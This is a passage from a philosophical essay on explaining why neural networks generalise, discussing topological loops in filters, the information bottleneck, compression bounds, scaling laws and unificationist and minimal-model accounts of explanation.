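The loop appears at 1 and disappears at 1.41, when the diagonals complete the triangles and fill the square, so its lifetime is 0.41. The six corners of a regular hexagon with sides of length 1 give a loop that lasts from 1 to 1.73. If we add a fifth point at the centre of the square, the loop never appears, because the triangles around that point fill in as soon as the sides appear. Researchers usually treat long-lived loops as real features of the data and short-lived ones as noise.

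### A loop of edge detectors

A convolutional network processes an image by sliding small grids of weights, called filters, across it. A three-by-three filter has nine weights, so we can treat it as a point in nine-dimensional space. Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson (2018), in *Exposition and Interpretation of the Topology of Neural Networks*, collected 6,400 first-layer filters from 100 networks trained on MNIST and kept the 1,920 in the most crowded regions. These points formed one loop that persisted across a wide range of scales. Each filter on the loop detects an edge, and the edge rotates as you go around. They found the same loop in 11 of the 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16, a larger network trained on photographs. *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* (2023) notes that this agrees with earlier findings about small patches of natural images.

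They then tested whether the loop helps a network to generalise by training three versions of a network on MNIST. One version had its first-layer filters fixed at evenly spaced points on an ideal loop, another had them fixed at random, and the third learned them in training. All three scored about 99 per cent on MNIST. On 26,032 photographs of house numbers from the SVHN collection, where random guessing would score 10 per cent, the average scores over three runs were 28 per cent with the loop, 12 per cent with random filters and 11 per cent with learned filters.

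Adding the loop is a real manipulation, and Rabiza counts it among the clearest evidence of its kind. He says it establishes sufficiency, meaning that the loop reliably improves performance. But the networks with free filters had the same design and training as the ones in which Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson first found the loop. They found it in filters pooled from a hundred networks, so any single network presumably had only a rough version of it. Even so, whatever loop the free networks learned helped no more than random filters did.

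The ideal filters also differed from the random ones in more than topology, because they were clean edge detectors covering every direction. Two further experiments could separate these properties:

- **Keep the loop but lose the edges.** Rotating all the filters together in nine-dimensional space preserves the loop and every distance between its points, but most rotations turn the edge detectors into other patterns.
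- **Keep most of the edges but break the loop.** Removing the filters for a narrow range of directions turns the loop into an arc, which has no hole, while most of the edge detectors remain.

Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson ran neither test. If the first change ruined performance on house numbers and the second barely affected it, the edge detectors, not the loop, would explain the improvement. This result seems more likely, since the next layer receives only what the filters detect, not the shape they form in nine dimensions.

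Their other findings leave the question open. Networks trained on greyscale versions of CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, reached about 77 per cent accuracy without a significant loop in the first layer, though one appeared in the second. Filters trained on SVHN formed a longer-lived loop than filters trained on MNIST (1.27 against 1.10), and a network trained on SVHN scored 54 per cent on MNIST. But SVHN's digits are more varied than MNIST's, and that variety could have produced both the stronger loop and the better generalisation.

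### Test accuracy without a test set

Corneanu, Madadi and colleagues (2020), in *Computing the Testing Error without a Testing Set*, applied persistent homology to the activity of whole networks. They treated each unit as a point and connected two units if their activations on the training images were highly correlated, even if no path in the network joined them. They calculated the average lifetime of the loops and the average midpoint between a loop's appearance and disappearance. Across their networks, the correlation with the generalisation gap (the difference between training and test performance) was −0.76 for the average lifetime and 0.82 for the average midpoint.

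A simple linear formula predicted test performance from these two averages, with mean errors of 4.6 to 8.45 percentage points on three kinds of image task. Corneanu and colleagues consider this as accurate as using a test set. But they had fitted the formula to other networks whose test results they knew. When they left out a whole data set and predicted its results from the rest, the mean errors on object recognition ranged from about 5 to 22 points, depending on the data and the network.

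The greater worry for an explanation is that the loops and the generalisation gap may have a common cause. To get a range of gaps, Corneanu and colleagues trained each design on all, half and 30 per cent of the available training data. Having less data usually widens the gap, and it may also change which units are correlated. The loops would then indicate the gap without explaining it, as a barometer's needle indicates a coming storm. Rabiza sees some support for dependence in the fact that engineers could use the measure, for example to decide when to stop training, but it could be useful for this even if the gap doesn't depend on the loops.

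A follow-up found another possible common cause, network depth. Ballester, Arnal Clemente and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting the generalization gap in neural networks using topological data analysis*, studied 96 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and 54 trained on SVHN. Their topological measures accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in the generalisation gap in the first group and 93 per cent in the second. When plotted by these measures, the networks clustered neatly by depth, which strongly affects the gap. The measures still correlated with performance among networks of the same depth, so depth is probably not the whole explanation. A rival method that doesn't use topology, and instead tests a network on altered copies of its data, accounted for 97 per cent of the variation in the first group.

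Ballester and colleagues suggest that developers could use their findings to push a network's topology in the favourable direction during training. This would be a useful experiment, because it would directly support Kostić's third condition if the gap shrank while the data and depth stayed the same, and the added pressure didn't work in some other way.

### Candidates and causes

Rabiza concludes that many topological accounts are only "candidate explanations". He finds them suggestive and useful, but says they haven't shown that changing the topology would change the outcome. He partly excuses this gap, since a topological property usually arises from many weights together and changing it also changes much else.

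He finds better evidence in graph neural networks, whose inputs are networks of points and lines. In one example, such a network predicts that a person will play basketball because the person has a tight group of friends who enjoy ball games. Some tools search for the smallest set of links in the input whose removal reverses a prediction, then confirm the reversal by running the network again without those links. This shows that the prediction depends on the pattern of links.

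Philosophers who favour mechanistic explanation can reply that the explanation works because it is causal. Changing part of the input changed the output. On this view, "tightly connected" is an abstract description of that cause, much as "heavy" is an abstract description of a rock that breaks a window.

Rabiza answers that the topology provides the explanation even in mixed cases, which he calls "causal–topological", a term borrowed from Ross. He also cites the philosopher Philippe Huneman, who distinguishes between saying that the shape of a food web makes it resilient and tracing how a disturbance passes from one species to the next. This is a good distinction between topological and mechanistic explanations, but it doesn't separate topological explanations from causal ones, because Woodward's account doesn't require tracing a process. If ecologists could rewire a food web without disturbing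 anything else, and its resilience changed, the wiring would be a cause of the resilience.

Topological explanations of generalisation remain candidates until an experiment supports them, and a successful experiment would make them causal explanations with topological causes. They would be non-causal if a proof linked the topology to the generalisation gap, as Olah's proof links width to failure. Ballester and colleagues mention work in that direction, a bound on the gap that uses the fractal dimension of the path a network's weights follow during training. However, this bound concerns the training path, not the loops in a finished network.

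### Salmon's cells

*Understanding Deep Learning with Statistical Relevance* (Räz, 2022) takes an information-theoretic approach based on an early theory of explanation by Wesley Salmon, who proposed it before he turned to causal processes. On that theory, we explain why a case had an outcome by dividing a population into cells and saying which cell the case belongs to. The division must be a homogeneous partition, meaning that no further information about the cases within a cell changes the probability of the outcome, and that different cells have different probabilities.

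Suppose a network receives one of four inputs, all equally common, and has to predict a label that is either 1 or 0:

| Input | Probability that the label is 1 |
| --- | --- |
| a | 0.9 |
| b | 0.9 |
| c | 0.2 |
| d | 0.2 |

The homogeneous partition is {a, b} and {c, d}. If we know that an input is in the first cell, learning that it is *a* tells us nothing more about the label. The partition {a, c} and {b, d} fails because *a* and *c* have different probabilities. Keeping all four inputs apart also fails, because it separates *a* from *b* even though they have the same probability. Salmon's theory applies the same requirement to the man on birth control pills. Men who take the pills and men who don't have the same chance of pregnancy, so they belong in one cell.

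Räz proves that homogeneous partitions are equivalent to minimal sufficient statistics, a standard idea in statistics. A statistic is a summary of the data, and it is sufficient if it keeps all the information in the data about what we want to know. A sufficient statistic is minimal if it discards everything it can without losing that information. Here the summary "first cell or second cell" is sufficient for the label and minimal.

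The information bottleneck extends this idea to summaries that lose some useful information. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020), in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, describe the underlying task as compressing a large input *X* into a smaller representation *T* that can still stand in for it when predicting *Y*. The mutual information I(A; B) is the average number of bits by which learning A reduces our uncertainty about B. The aim is to choose *T* so as to minimise

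> I(X; T) − β I(T; Y)

where β says how much a bit about the label is worth compared with a bit about the input. With β = 5, the four inputs give these results:

| Inputs that T groups together | I(X; T) | I(T; Y) | Objective |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2 | 0.397 | 0.01 |
| a with b, c with d | 1 | 0.397 | −0.99 |
| a with c, b with d | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| All four | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Salmon's partition has the lowest value in the table. It halves the information about the input and loses none about the label. With β = 2, grouping all four inputs together would give a lower value, because the information about the label, multiplied by β, would no longer outweigh the information kept about the input. As β grows without limit, the best representation approaches a minimal sufficient statistic.

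Such a summary might also help a network to generalise. Suppose there are 40 training examples, ten for each input. A learner that keeps the inputs apart has to estimate the 0.9 for *a* from ten examples, with a typical error of about 0.09. A learner that groups *a* with *b* has 20 examples for the same estimate, which reduces the typical error to about 0.07.

### What "sub-causal" means

In the preprint of his paper, Räz (2020) calls the resulting kind of explanation "general, mathematical, and sub-causal". "Sub-causal" fits Salmon's theory well, because a partition records which facts change the probability of an outcome without showing whether they cause it. For example, the position of a barometer's needle is statistically relevant to a storm but does not cause it. Salmon came to think that such patterns need a causal explanation themselves, so they lie underneath causal explanation without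 replacing it.

Suppose nearly all the cows in a collection of photographs stand on grass. Grass then raises the probability of the label "cow", so a good representation for that collection will keep information about grass. This helps to explain why a network does well on new photographs from the same source, even though grass doesn't make anything a cow. But it gives no reason to expect the network to recognise a cow on a beach.

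The direction problem also returns, because mutual information is symmetric (I(X; T) equals I(T; X)). We can't tell from these quantities whether the representation explains the success or the other way round. Räz's theorem also concerns the best summary of the data. It can help explain why an actual network generalises only if training produces something like that summary, which is an empirical claim.

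### Two phases of training

The evidence for that claim came from Naftali Tishby, a co-inventor of the information bottleneck, and his student Ravid Shwartz-Ziv. In September 2017, Quanta Magazine's *New Theory Cracks Open the Black Box of Deep Learning* reported that their experiments showed networks discarding irrelevant detail from the input, at least in the cases they had studied.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby tracked how much information each layer carried about the input and the label during training, and described two phases. In a short first phase, the layers gained information about the label. In a much longer second phase, they lost information about the input while keeping what they needed for the label. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed this compression to the randomness of ordinary training, which uses only a small sample of the data at each step, and argued that the compression made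 networks generalise.

Saxe and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, which they first presented in 2018, traced most of the pattern to the activation function. The original networks used tanh, which flattens out at −1 and 1. To estimate information, researchers sorted each unit's output into bins. We can reproduce the effect with a single unit, four equally common inputs (−1, −0.5, 0.5 and 1) and bins of width 0.1:

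| Unit | Outputs | Bins occupied | Measured information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| tanh(x) | −0.76, −0.46, 0.46, 0.76 | 4 | 2 bits |
| tanh(5x) | −0.9999, −0.987, 0.987, 0.9999 | 2 | 1 bit |
| ReLU(x) | 0, 0, 0.5, 1 | 3 | 1.5 bits |
| ReLU(5x) | 0, 0, 2.5, 5 | 3 | 1.5 bits |

When the weight grows from 1 to 5, the tanh unit's four outputs remain distinct, so a precise enough measurement could still recover the input exactly, but the unit appears to lose half its information. The ReLU unit shows no change. Weights often grow during training, so a tanh network can seem to compress only because its outputs fall into the end bins.

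Saxe and colleagues also tested whether compression is linked to generalisation. Some of their networks generalised without compressing, and others compressed but did not generalise well. Compression also appeared when every training step used the whole data set, which removes the sampling noise that was supposed to cause it. Networks did discard information about irrelevant parts of an input, but they did so while learning the task, not in a separate phase afterwards.

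Tishby and Shwartz-Ziv replied that poor estimates had hidden the compression in ReLU networks. Results published in 2019 by Ivan Chelombiev, Conor Houghton and Cian O'Donnell partly supported this reply. Using bins that adapt to the range of a unit's outputs, they found compression without saturation in some networks. But the amount varied widely with the starting weights, and only compression in the last layer was associated with better generalisation. The same year, Goldfeld and other co-authors argued that the binned measure tracks clustering, in which a network moves its representations of inputs from the same class closer together. A network can do this without losing any information about the inputs.

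### If networks can generalise without compressing

Even a network that does compress may fail to generalise. In 2019 Shwartz-Ziv and others conjectured an upper limit on the generalisation gap that depends on how much information a layer keeps about the input. *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues, 2023) explains why this limit fails when the layer itself is learned from the training data. For example, a network could memorise 10,000 training images with balanced labels, so that its last hidden layer outputs the correct label for those images and 0 for everything else. That layer keeps at most one bit of information about the input, so the conjectured limit on the gap is below two percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence. But the network labels every training image correctly and only half of the new ones, a gap of 50 points.

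Kawaguchi and colleagues repaired the theorem by adding a second quantity. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, their limit on the gap is

> √( (I(X; Z | Y) + I(φ; S) + 1) / n )

where *n* is the number of training examples and *Z* is the representation in some layer. The first quantity is the information that *Z* keeps about the input beyond what the label accounts for. The second measures how much the layers that compute *Z*, written φ, depend on the particular training set *S*. The memorising network scores very well on the first quantity and very badly on the second, because its weights have to store thousands of labels. The limit is then too high to promise anything, as it should be.

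This theorem gives the information bottleneck a sound mathematical basis, but only for the weaker claim that controlling the bottleneck is one way to limit the gap and, as Kawaguchi and colleagues say, "not the only or necessary way". There are also working counterexamples to the stronger claim. In 2018 Jörn-Henrik Jacobsen, Arnold Smeulders and Edouard Oyallon built an image classifier whose input can be recovered exactly from every layer before the final classification step. It was about as accurate as comparable ordinary networks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Better ways to estimate information can't remove this counterexample, because its layers are reversible by design. As of 2026 it is therefore still untenable to claim that all networks generalise because they compress, though this may be true of some.

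It is hard to tell which networks generalise well because they compress. Suppose both quantities in the theorem are small for a network, and so is its generalisation gap. The theorem shows that a small gap was to be expected, which is enough for an explanation on Hempel's account. But if the network would have generalised just as well without compressing, its generalisation doesn't depend on compression, and by Kostić's third condition or Woodward's account the compression doesn't explain it. To test for this dependence, researchers would have to change how much that network compresses while holding the other influences on the gap fixed. Kawaguchi and colleagues found that the two quantities predict the gap well across many networks. This is encouraging, but like the strong correlations found in the studies of loops, it doesn't establish that the gap depends on compression.

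Räz's equivalence between Salmon's partitions and minimal sufficient statistics doesn't depend on any of this. But it loses its general link to trained networks, because that link assumes that they solve the bottleneck problem. Salmon's cells can still explain a limit on accuracy. With the four inputs above, the best possible rule predicts 1 for *a* and *b* and 0 for *c* and *d*, and it is right 85 per cent of the time on average. No network can have a higher expected accuracy on new cases, whether or not it compresses its inputs. To raise this limit, an engineer would have to give the network further information about each case, enough to split one of the cells.

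## Explanation by unification

The colleague's proof about the incubator alarm also covers Olah's three intervals on a line, with only a few words changed. On the unificationist view, an argument explains because it belongs to a small stock of arguments that scientists can reuse. In 1974 the philosopher Michael Friedman argued that science gives us understanding by reducing the number of facts we must accept without explanation. For example, Newton's laws let physicists derive Galileo's law of falling bodies, which had been a separate fact. Philip Kitcher's *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World* (1989) keeps Friedman's idea but counts patterns of argument instead of facts.

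### Counting patterns

To get a pattern, Kitcher takes a derivation and replaces some of its words with dummy letters. The colleague's proof becomes:

Every network of design N passes its input through a single chain of functions, none of which reverses direction, so its score never reverses direction. Task T requires a score that reverses direction, so no network of design N can perform it.

Kitcher calls each line a schematic sentence. The pattern also has filling instructions, which specify what may replace the letters (here, a network design for N and a classification task for T). Finally, it includes a record of which lines are premises and which follow from others. We get the colleague's proof if we fill in the broken alarm's design and its task, and Olah's case if we fill in sigmoid networks with one unit per layer and the three intervals.

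A pattern is stringent if arguments must have a lot in common to fit it. We could loosen this one by replacing "reverses direction" with another dummy letter. It would then fit more arguments, but they would be less alike. At the extreme, the pattern "premises, therefore conclusion" fits every argument, but it is too loose to unify them.

Kitcher then considers everything that a scientific community accepts. He looks for the set of derivations that yields the most conclusions from the fewest patterns while keeping those patterns stringent. He counts a derivation as an explanation if it belongs to that set. He gives no formula for weighing these aims against each other, and he allows that the ranking of sets may sometimes be indeterminate.

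This gives him a way to exclude irrelevant premises. Suppose a magician casts a spell on some table salt, which then dissolves in water. All "hexed" salt dissolves in water, but chemists can use a single pattern of argument to derive that both hexed and ordinary salt dissolve. An argument about spells would add a pattern without adding a conclusion.

Kitcher also reverses the usual order by basing causation on explanation. He thinks we take one thing to depend causally on another because our best system of arguments derives the first from the second. An argument can therefore explain by unifying, without citing a cause.

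### Networks that learn random labels

Generalisation looks like a good subject for this approach, since it needs an explanation that covers many different networks. An experiment published by Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues in 2017 made such an explanation seem harder to find. They replaced the correct labels in CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of ten kinds of object, with random ones and trained image networks on the result. The networks learned the random labels perfectly, which could not help them with new photographs, yet networks of the same design generalised well when trained on the real labels.

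The result was a problem for two standard measures of how easily a learner overfits. The VC dimension of a class of functions is the size of the largest set of examples for which the class can fit every possible assignment of two labels. Rademacher complexity measures how well the class can fit random labels. Both measures describe all the functions a network could compute, so neither changes when real labels replace random ones. If the network can fit any labels, the limits they give on test error are too high to be useful. Zhang and colleagues concluded that no one had yet found a precise measure by which such enormous networks are simple, and they repeated the claim in 2021.

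### Wilson's argument

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, replies that older theories of generalisation already cover this case. He argues that they also cover benign overfitting, double descent and the success of models with more parameters than training examples. In benign overfitting, a model fits even the noise in its training data and still predicts well. In double descent, test error falls, rises and then falls again as the model grows.

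His central idea is a soft inductive bias. A learner with this kind of bias can represent almost any function, but it prefers some functions to others that fit the data equally well. Suppose we fit a cubic polynomial to the points (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). Infinitely many cubics pass through all three. We choose the one with the lowest penalty, where the penalty is

> w₀² + 10w₁² + 100w₂² + 1000w₃²

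and each *w* is the coefficient of a power of *x*. The winner is about 0.99*x* + 0.01*x*³, which is nearly a straight line. The same learner could have fitted any other three heights at those points. Wilson does this with polynomials of order 150, which follow simple data with simple curves but can also fit pure noise perfectly.

Wilson and Pavel Izmailov had already reproduced a version of the random-label experiment in 2020 using a Gaussian process, an older statistical method that predicts by comparing new cases with the training cases. The Gaussian process fitted every label in CIFAR-10, including the ones they had altered. It still made reasonable predictions for new photographs, but these got steadily worse as the number of altered labels grew.

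In Kitcher's terms, Wilson's argument has roughly this pattern:

> 1. Learner L can fit a wide range of data, and is biased toward simple functions among those that fit equally well.
> 2. A simple function fits the data in S well.
> 3. So L fits S with a simple function.
> 4. A simple function that fits its training data well has low error on new data from the same source.
> 5. So L has low error on new data from the source of S.

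L can be a polynomial, a Gaussian process or a network with a billion weights. If the labels in S are random, line 2 is false and the argument fails.

### The compression bound

A theorem supports line 4. Let *n* be the number of training examples, *C* the compressed length of the trained network in bits, and *d* the permitted chance that the guarantee fails. Then, with a probability of at least 1 − *d*,

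> test error ≤ training error + √( (C ln 2 + ln(1/d)) / 2n )

Here "test error" means the expected error on new examples from the same source. (Wilson's version includes a small correction for the way files mark where they end, which makes no visible difference below.) The proof takes three steps:

1. Consider one function that somebody chose before seeing the training data. Its training error is an average over *n* independent examples. By a standard inequality, the chance that its true error is higher than this average by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²).
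2. Training chooses a function after seeing the data, so the guarantee has to hold for all candidates at once. Allow a function with a description of *C* bits to fail with probability *d* × 2^(−C). If no description is the beginning of another, these probabilities add up to at most *d*.
3. Set e^(−2nε²) equal to *d* × 2^(−C) and solve for ε. The answer is the square root in the formula.

With a million examples and *d* = 0.05, the results are:

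| Compressed length C | Amount added to training error |
| --- | --- |
| 20,000 bits | 0.08 |
| 2,000,000 bits | 0.83 |
| 3,300,000 bits | 1.07 |

The last row describes a network that has memorised a million random labels from ten classes. Each label carries about 3.3 bits, and the network has to store them all. The bound then exceeds 1, which guarantees nothing because no error rate can be higher than 1. The formula does not include the number of weights, so a huge network can have a strong guarantee if it compresses well. Compressed length is the kind of measure that Zhang and colleagues had asked for, because it can be small for a network trained on real labels but not for one that has memorised random ones.

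Useful bounds exist for real networks too. Wilson cites a 2022 result by Sanae Lotfi and colleagues, who showed that, with at least 95 per cent probability, a network with millions of parameters had an error of at most 16.6 per cent on CIFAR-10. For a network that makes no errors on 50,000 training images, the formula above gives that limit only if the network compresses to about 4,000 bits (500 bytes).

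### Does the bound explain the error?

An upper limit of 16.6 per cent on a network's error can help explain why the error isn't 40 per cent, but not why it is 5 per cent rather than 15, because both are below the limit.

The error also needn't depend on the compressed length. Suppose an image classifier compresses to 20,000 bits, and we change its answers to two million pictures of random static, tossing a coin for each one. Describing the new classifier takes about two million more bits, so with a million training examples the bound adds over 0.8 to the training error. But if the source of the photographs never produces static, the classifier's error on new photographs doesn't change. So on an account like Woodward's or Jansson and Saatsi's, the shorter description doesn't explain the low error by itself.

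Double descent is even harder to explain with the bound, because a full explanation has to cover why error rises to a peak near the size at which the model can just fit its training data. An upper bound on error cannot imply that error rises, and error need not fall when the bound does.

Wilson explains the rise and fall with a different measure, effective dimensionality, which roughly counts the directions in weight space that the data determine. It grows until the model can fit all the data and then shrinks. For example, in a linear model with more parameters than examples, the standard solution spreads the signal over many small weights, so the data determine each one less strongly. Wilson reports that Lotfi and colleagues' bounds also tracked the second descent, because larger networks fitted the data about equally well and could be more compressible. However, "simple" means a short file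 in one derivation and few well-determined directions in another. Wilson argues that the bounds make both notions precise, but his examples have less in common than the single pattern suggests.

Each use of the bound derives a limit on one number, the test error, from two others, the training error and the compressed length. By Friedman's count, this reduces the number of brute facts only if something general explains why trained networks compress so well. Wilson thinks larger networks have a stronger bias towards compressible functions, and he suggests that they have proportionally more weight settings that are both simple and accurate. But he says the reason for this bias is an open question. The bound makes it much less puzzling that a network able to memorise noise can also generalise, but it does not explain why training finds the compressible networks.

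### Bald Rotarians and fitted curves

In *Explanation and determination*, Gijsbers (2011) argues that unification is neither sufficient nor necessary for explanation. To show that it isn't sufficient, he imagines that all we know about a town is a list of its residents' names, their club memberships and whether each is bald. Every member of the Rotary club is bald, so we can derive each member's baldness from "all Rotarians are bald". If the club is large enough, these derivations unify what we know, because the number of conclusions makes up for the extra argument pattern. But membership doesn't explain why any of them is bald.

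A unificationist could reply that biology would make the Rotary pattern redundant, just as chemistry makes the hexed-salt pattern redundant. But in Gijsbers's case nobody knows the relevant biology, and Kitcher's standard applies to what a community accepts at the time. The reply therefore works only if we judge explanations by a more complete science than the one we have.

People who study networks often have generalisations that unify results without explaining them. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues trained language models of many sizes and fitted a curve to their losses. The loss was roughly proportional to N^(−0.076), where N is the number of parameters, so a tenfold increase in size cut it by about 16 per cent. This scaling law unifies many results and is very useful for planning, but it doesn't explain why one model has a lower loss than another, just as the Rotary rule doesn't explain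 why John is bald. Size may well be a cause of the lower loss, but the evidence for that comes from the experiments in which researchers varied it. The curve also doesn't explain why the exponent is 0.076.

Utkarsh Sharma and Kaplan proposed a reason in the same year. They treated the data as lying on a smooth surface with far fewer dimensions than the inputs have numbers. Photographs of one object under varying light and from varying angles, for example, contain thousands of pixels but differ in only a few ways. If that surface has D dimensions, the exponent follows in a few steps:

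1. A ReLU network computes a function made of flat pieces, and the number of pieces it can use well grows in proportion to N.
2. Halving the width of every piece takes 2^D times as many pieces, so the width is proportional to N^(−1/D).
3. A flat piece misses a smooth curve by an amount proportional to the square of its width.
4. The squared error is therefore proportional to the fourth power of the width, which is N^(−4/D).

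With eight dimensions the exponent is 0.5, so a network with 16 times as many parameters has a quarter of the error. An exponent of 0.076 would need about 53 dimensions. Unlike the fitted curve, the derivation implies how the exponent would change if the data had a different dimension. Sharma and Kaplan tested this by training networks to imitate random networks whose dimension they could vary, and reported that the exponents changed as predicted.

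In this derivation, a measured dimension doesn't always determine the exponent. If the function to be learned doesn't vary along some directions on the surface, fewer pieces are enough and the error can fall faster. In 2021 Yasaman Bahri and colleagues distinguished this regime from another in which random variation limits performance and the exponent is 1 whatever the data's dimension. Wilson points out that scaling laws also occur in linear models, which don't build curves out of flat pieces. He and his co-authors have used generalisation bounds to describe a scaling law for language models. The same curve may therefore have different explanations in different systems, and a good fit isn't enough to establish which one applies.

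To show that unification isn't necessary either, Gijsbers uses Max Planck's work on the radiation from hot bodies. Planck explained its spectrum by supposing that the vibrating parts of a hot body can hold energy only in whole multiples of a fixed amount. This clashed with classical physics, which treated energy as continuous, so at first it left physics less unified. One could object that quantum theory later unified far more than it broke up. Gijsbers answers that Planck would already have had a good explanation if he had been willing to believe his premise. He thinks unification gives us reason to believe an explanation's premises but isn't what makes it an explanation. The engineer's account of the dead unit supports him. It cites an odd fact about a single network, that one weight happened to start at exactly zero, and still explains why training never moved that weight.

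### Deriving a fact from itself

Gijsbers also finds a fault inside Kitcher's machinery. Suppose we replace the colleague's pattern with this one:

> No network of design N can perform task T.
> So no network of design N can perform task T.

Suppose we replace the original argument pattern with one that derives every fact from itself, and allow only the designs and tasks for which the original worked. The replacement has the same conclusions and is at least as stringent, so by Kitcher's criteria it unifies just as well, even though each derivation assumes the fact it derives.

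Kitcher anticipated this problem in 1981 and proposed rejecting any pattern that could yield every sentence if we relaxed its filling instructions. This test excludes "P, therefore P", but the replacement above passes because its conclusions always concern what some network can't do. Gijsbers adds that the test excludes ordinary logical steps, such as inferring B from A and "if A then B", which can be part of a good explanation.

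Gerhard Schurz and Karel Lambert offer a better repair. On their account, a fact adds to unification only when it moves from the facts we assume to the facts we derive, and each new hypothesis reduces unification. A fact derived from itself is still assumed, so it adds nothing. Gijsbers accepts this as an account of unification but not of explanation, since the rule about bald Rotarians still increases unification overall.

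### Running the patterns backwards

Kitcher thinks unification can also solve the direction problem. We usually explain an object's size by how it came into being and how it has changed since, a pattern that works for flagpoles, organisms and stars. Deriving sizes from shadows works only for objects that cast shadows. We could extend this pattern by saying what shadow a galaxy or a DNA molecule would cast under special conditions, but Kitcher rules out patterns in which a mix of unlike properties counts as a single property. Adding the shadow pattern therefore gives us one more pattern but no new conclusions.

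Gijsbers answers by reversing the origin pattern, so that it derives an object's earlier states from its final state and the changes it went through. The basic laws of physics work equally well in both directions of time, so with complete information the backward pattern yields as many conclusions as the forward one. Barnes, in *Explanatory Unification and the Problem of Asymmetry*, likewise concludes that Kitcher's theory can't account for the direction of explanation. Schurz and Lambert avoid the problem by giving a bonus to arguments that run from causes to effects, but this doesn't help when the explanation relies on a theorem.

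Kitcher's reply does work for the compression bound. Suppose a network trained on a million examples has a test error 0.4 higher than its training error. Unless the sample was unlucky, the bound implies that the network can't be compressed below about 460,000 bits. The poor generalisation doesn't explain why the network is hard to compress. On Kitcher's account, this is because we can derive limits on compressed length from the network itself, whether or not it generalises badly, so deriving them from its errors would add an extra argument pattern.

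His reply also gives the right answer for the incubator network, but for a doubtful reason. A score of 1 could come from *x* = 3 or *x* = −3, so backward derivations yield fewer conclusions than forward ones. But in the reversible image classifier that Jacobsen and his co-authors built, each layer before the final step determines the previous layer, so backward derivations through those layers yield as many conclusions as forward ones. The earlier layers still explain the later ones, so the number of conclusions can't be the reason.

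### One schema for many outputs

Buijsman suggests unification as one possible way to explain a network's individual outputs. Such an explanation would group many input-output pairs under one argument schema, even if it didn't show what would happen under different conditions. He notes that Robert Knowles argued in 2021 against unificationist accounts of mathematical explanation. One possible reason for doubt is that arithmetic would explain why Mother can't divide her strawberries evenly among her children just as well if nobody else had ever tried to share anything.

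For the working incubator network, a good schema is easy to find: the alarm sounds whenever the temperature is more than two degrees from its target. This covers every input, and a nurse could apply it. But another schema is always available and takes even less work to find: "the network's function gives *y* for input *x*, so the output is *y*". In *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, Beisbart considers arguments of this form when he asks whether networks can explain phenomena such as the weather. We can describe any network's workings in this form by changing only the function, but he finds the similarity "too superficial" to provide the unification found elsewhere in science.

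His objection also applies to Buijsman's suggestion. A schema that names a particular function covers one network, and replacing the function with a dummy letter makes the schema cover all networks but require almost nothing of them. A useful schema has to be more informative than that and much shorter than a list of the outputs. Large networks may have short descriptions, as the compression bounds show, but a compressed file of 20,000 bits isn't an argument anybody can follow.

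A short and readable schema can still cite a unit that has no effect on the output. We earlier gave the incubator network a third unit, h₃, which equals h₂ on every input but has no effect on the score. "h₃ is above 2, so the alarm sounds" groups all the alarms for cold incubators, just as the same sentence about h₂ does. Kitcher could reject the version with h₃ because a more general pattern, multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results, makes it redundant. But this reply relies on the network's weights, and grouping inputs with outputs was supposed to be enough. The patching experiment distinguished the two units by changing one activation at a time.

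## Why different networks end up alike

Suppose an engineer trains the incubator alarm twice from different random starting weights. In one copy, the first unit responds to heat and the second to cold. In the other, these roles are swapped, or the weights into the units are twice as large and the weights out of them half as large. Both alarms still sound at the same temperatures. Similarly, two image classifiers that start with millions of unrelated random weights usually reach nearly the same accuracy, and their first layers usually contain similar edge detectors. Patching can show what each unit does in one network, but it can't explain why the two networks ended up so similar.

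Networks can be alike in what they do or in how they represent their inputs internally, and the first doesn't guarantee the second. One way to explain these resemblances is to show that the differences between networks don't matter. Another is to show that the task leaves little room for differences.

### Details that make no difference

In *Minimal Model Explanations*, Batterman and Rice (2014) ask why systems with very different parts behave alike on a large scale. One of their examples models a fluid as particles on a hexagonal grid, which looks nothing like a real fluid. Each particle moves one step at a time in one of six directions. When particles collide with a total momentum of zero, their directions turn by 60 degrees. With thousands of particles and some averaging, the pattern of motion matches that of real liquids. In a pipe, for instance, the flow is fastest in the middle and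 slows towards the walls along a parabola.

On most accounts of how models explain, the grid would explain water's behaviour through features that the two share. Batterman and Rice think that a minimal model explanation also has to show why those features are necessary for the behaviour, why all the other details are irrelevant, and why such different systems share them.

They get their answers from renormalisation, a technique that repeatedly replaces a system with a coarser version of itself. If the system is a grid of particles that each point up or down, one step might replace every block of four with a single particle that points the way most of them did. Systems belong to the same universality class if they end up in the same final state, which further steps leave unchanged. The fluids in the grid model's class share three features: particles affect only their neighbours, the number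 of particles and their total momentum stay constant, and no direction in space is special.

We can follow a similar procedure by hand with random numbers. We start with a coin toss that gives +1 or −1, add two independent tosses, and divide by √2. This changes the shape of the distribution but not its variance. We then do the same with two independent copies of the result, and keep repeating. Excess kurtosis, which is zero for a bell curve, halves at every step. It starts at −2 for the coin and −1.2 for a number drawn evenly from an interval, and after ten steps it is about −0.002 and −0.001. Both distributions approach a bell curve, which the procedure leaves unchanged.

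### Does irrelevance explain anything?

Lange (2015), in *On "Minimal Model Explanations"*, objects that this account gives explanation no direction. The grid and the water are both members of a class. If shared membership lets the grid explain the water, it should also let the water explain the grid, but scientists don't use real liquids to explain simple models. He adds that belonging to the class is itself a common feature, so the account may turn into the kind of common-features account that Batterman and Rice reject. He also thinks an explanation can be complete even if it makes us wonder why its premises hold.

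*Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations* answers that the explanandum is a pattern across many systems, not the water, and that the grid isn't the explanans, so the question of which explains the other doesn't arise. This seems right. The halving explains why sums of coin tosses and sums of evenly drawn numbers look alike, though neither explains the other. The objection about common features is harder to avoid, but it may matter less, since the halving is informative whatever we call its result.

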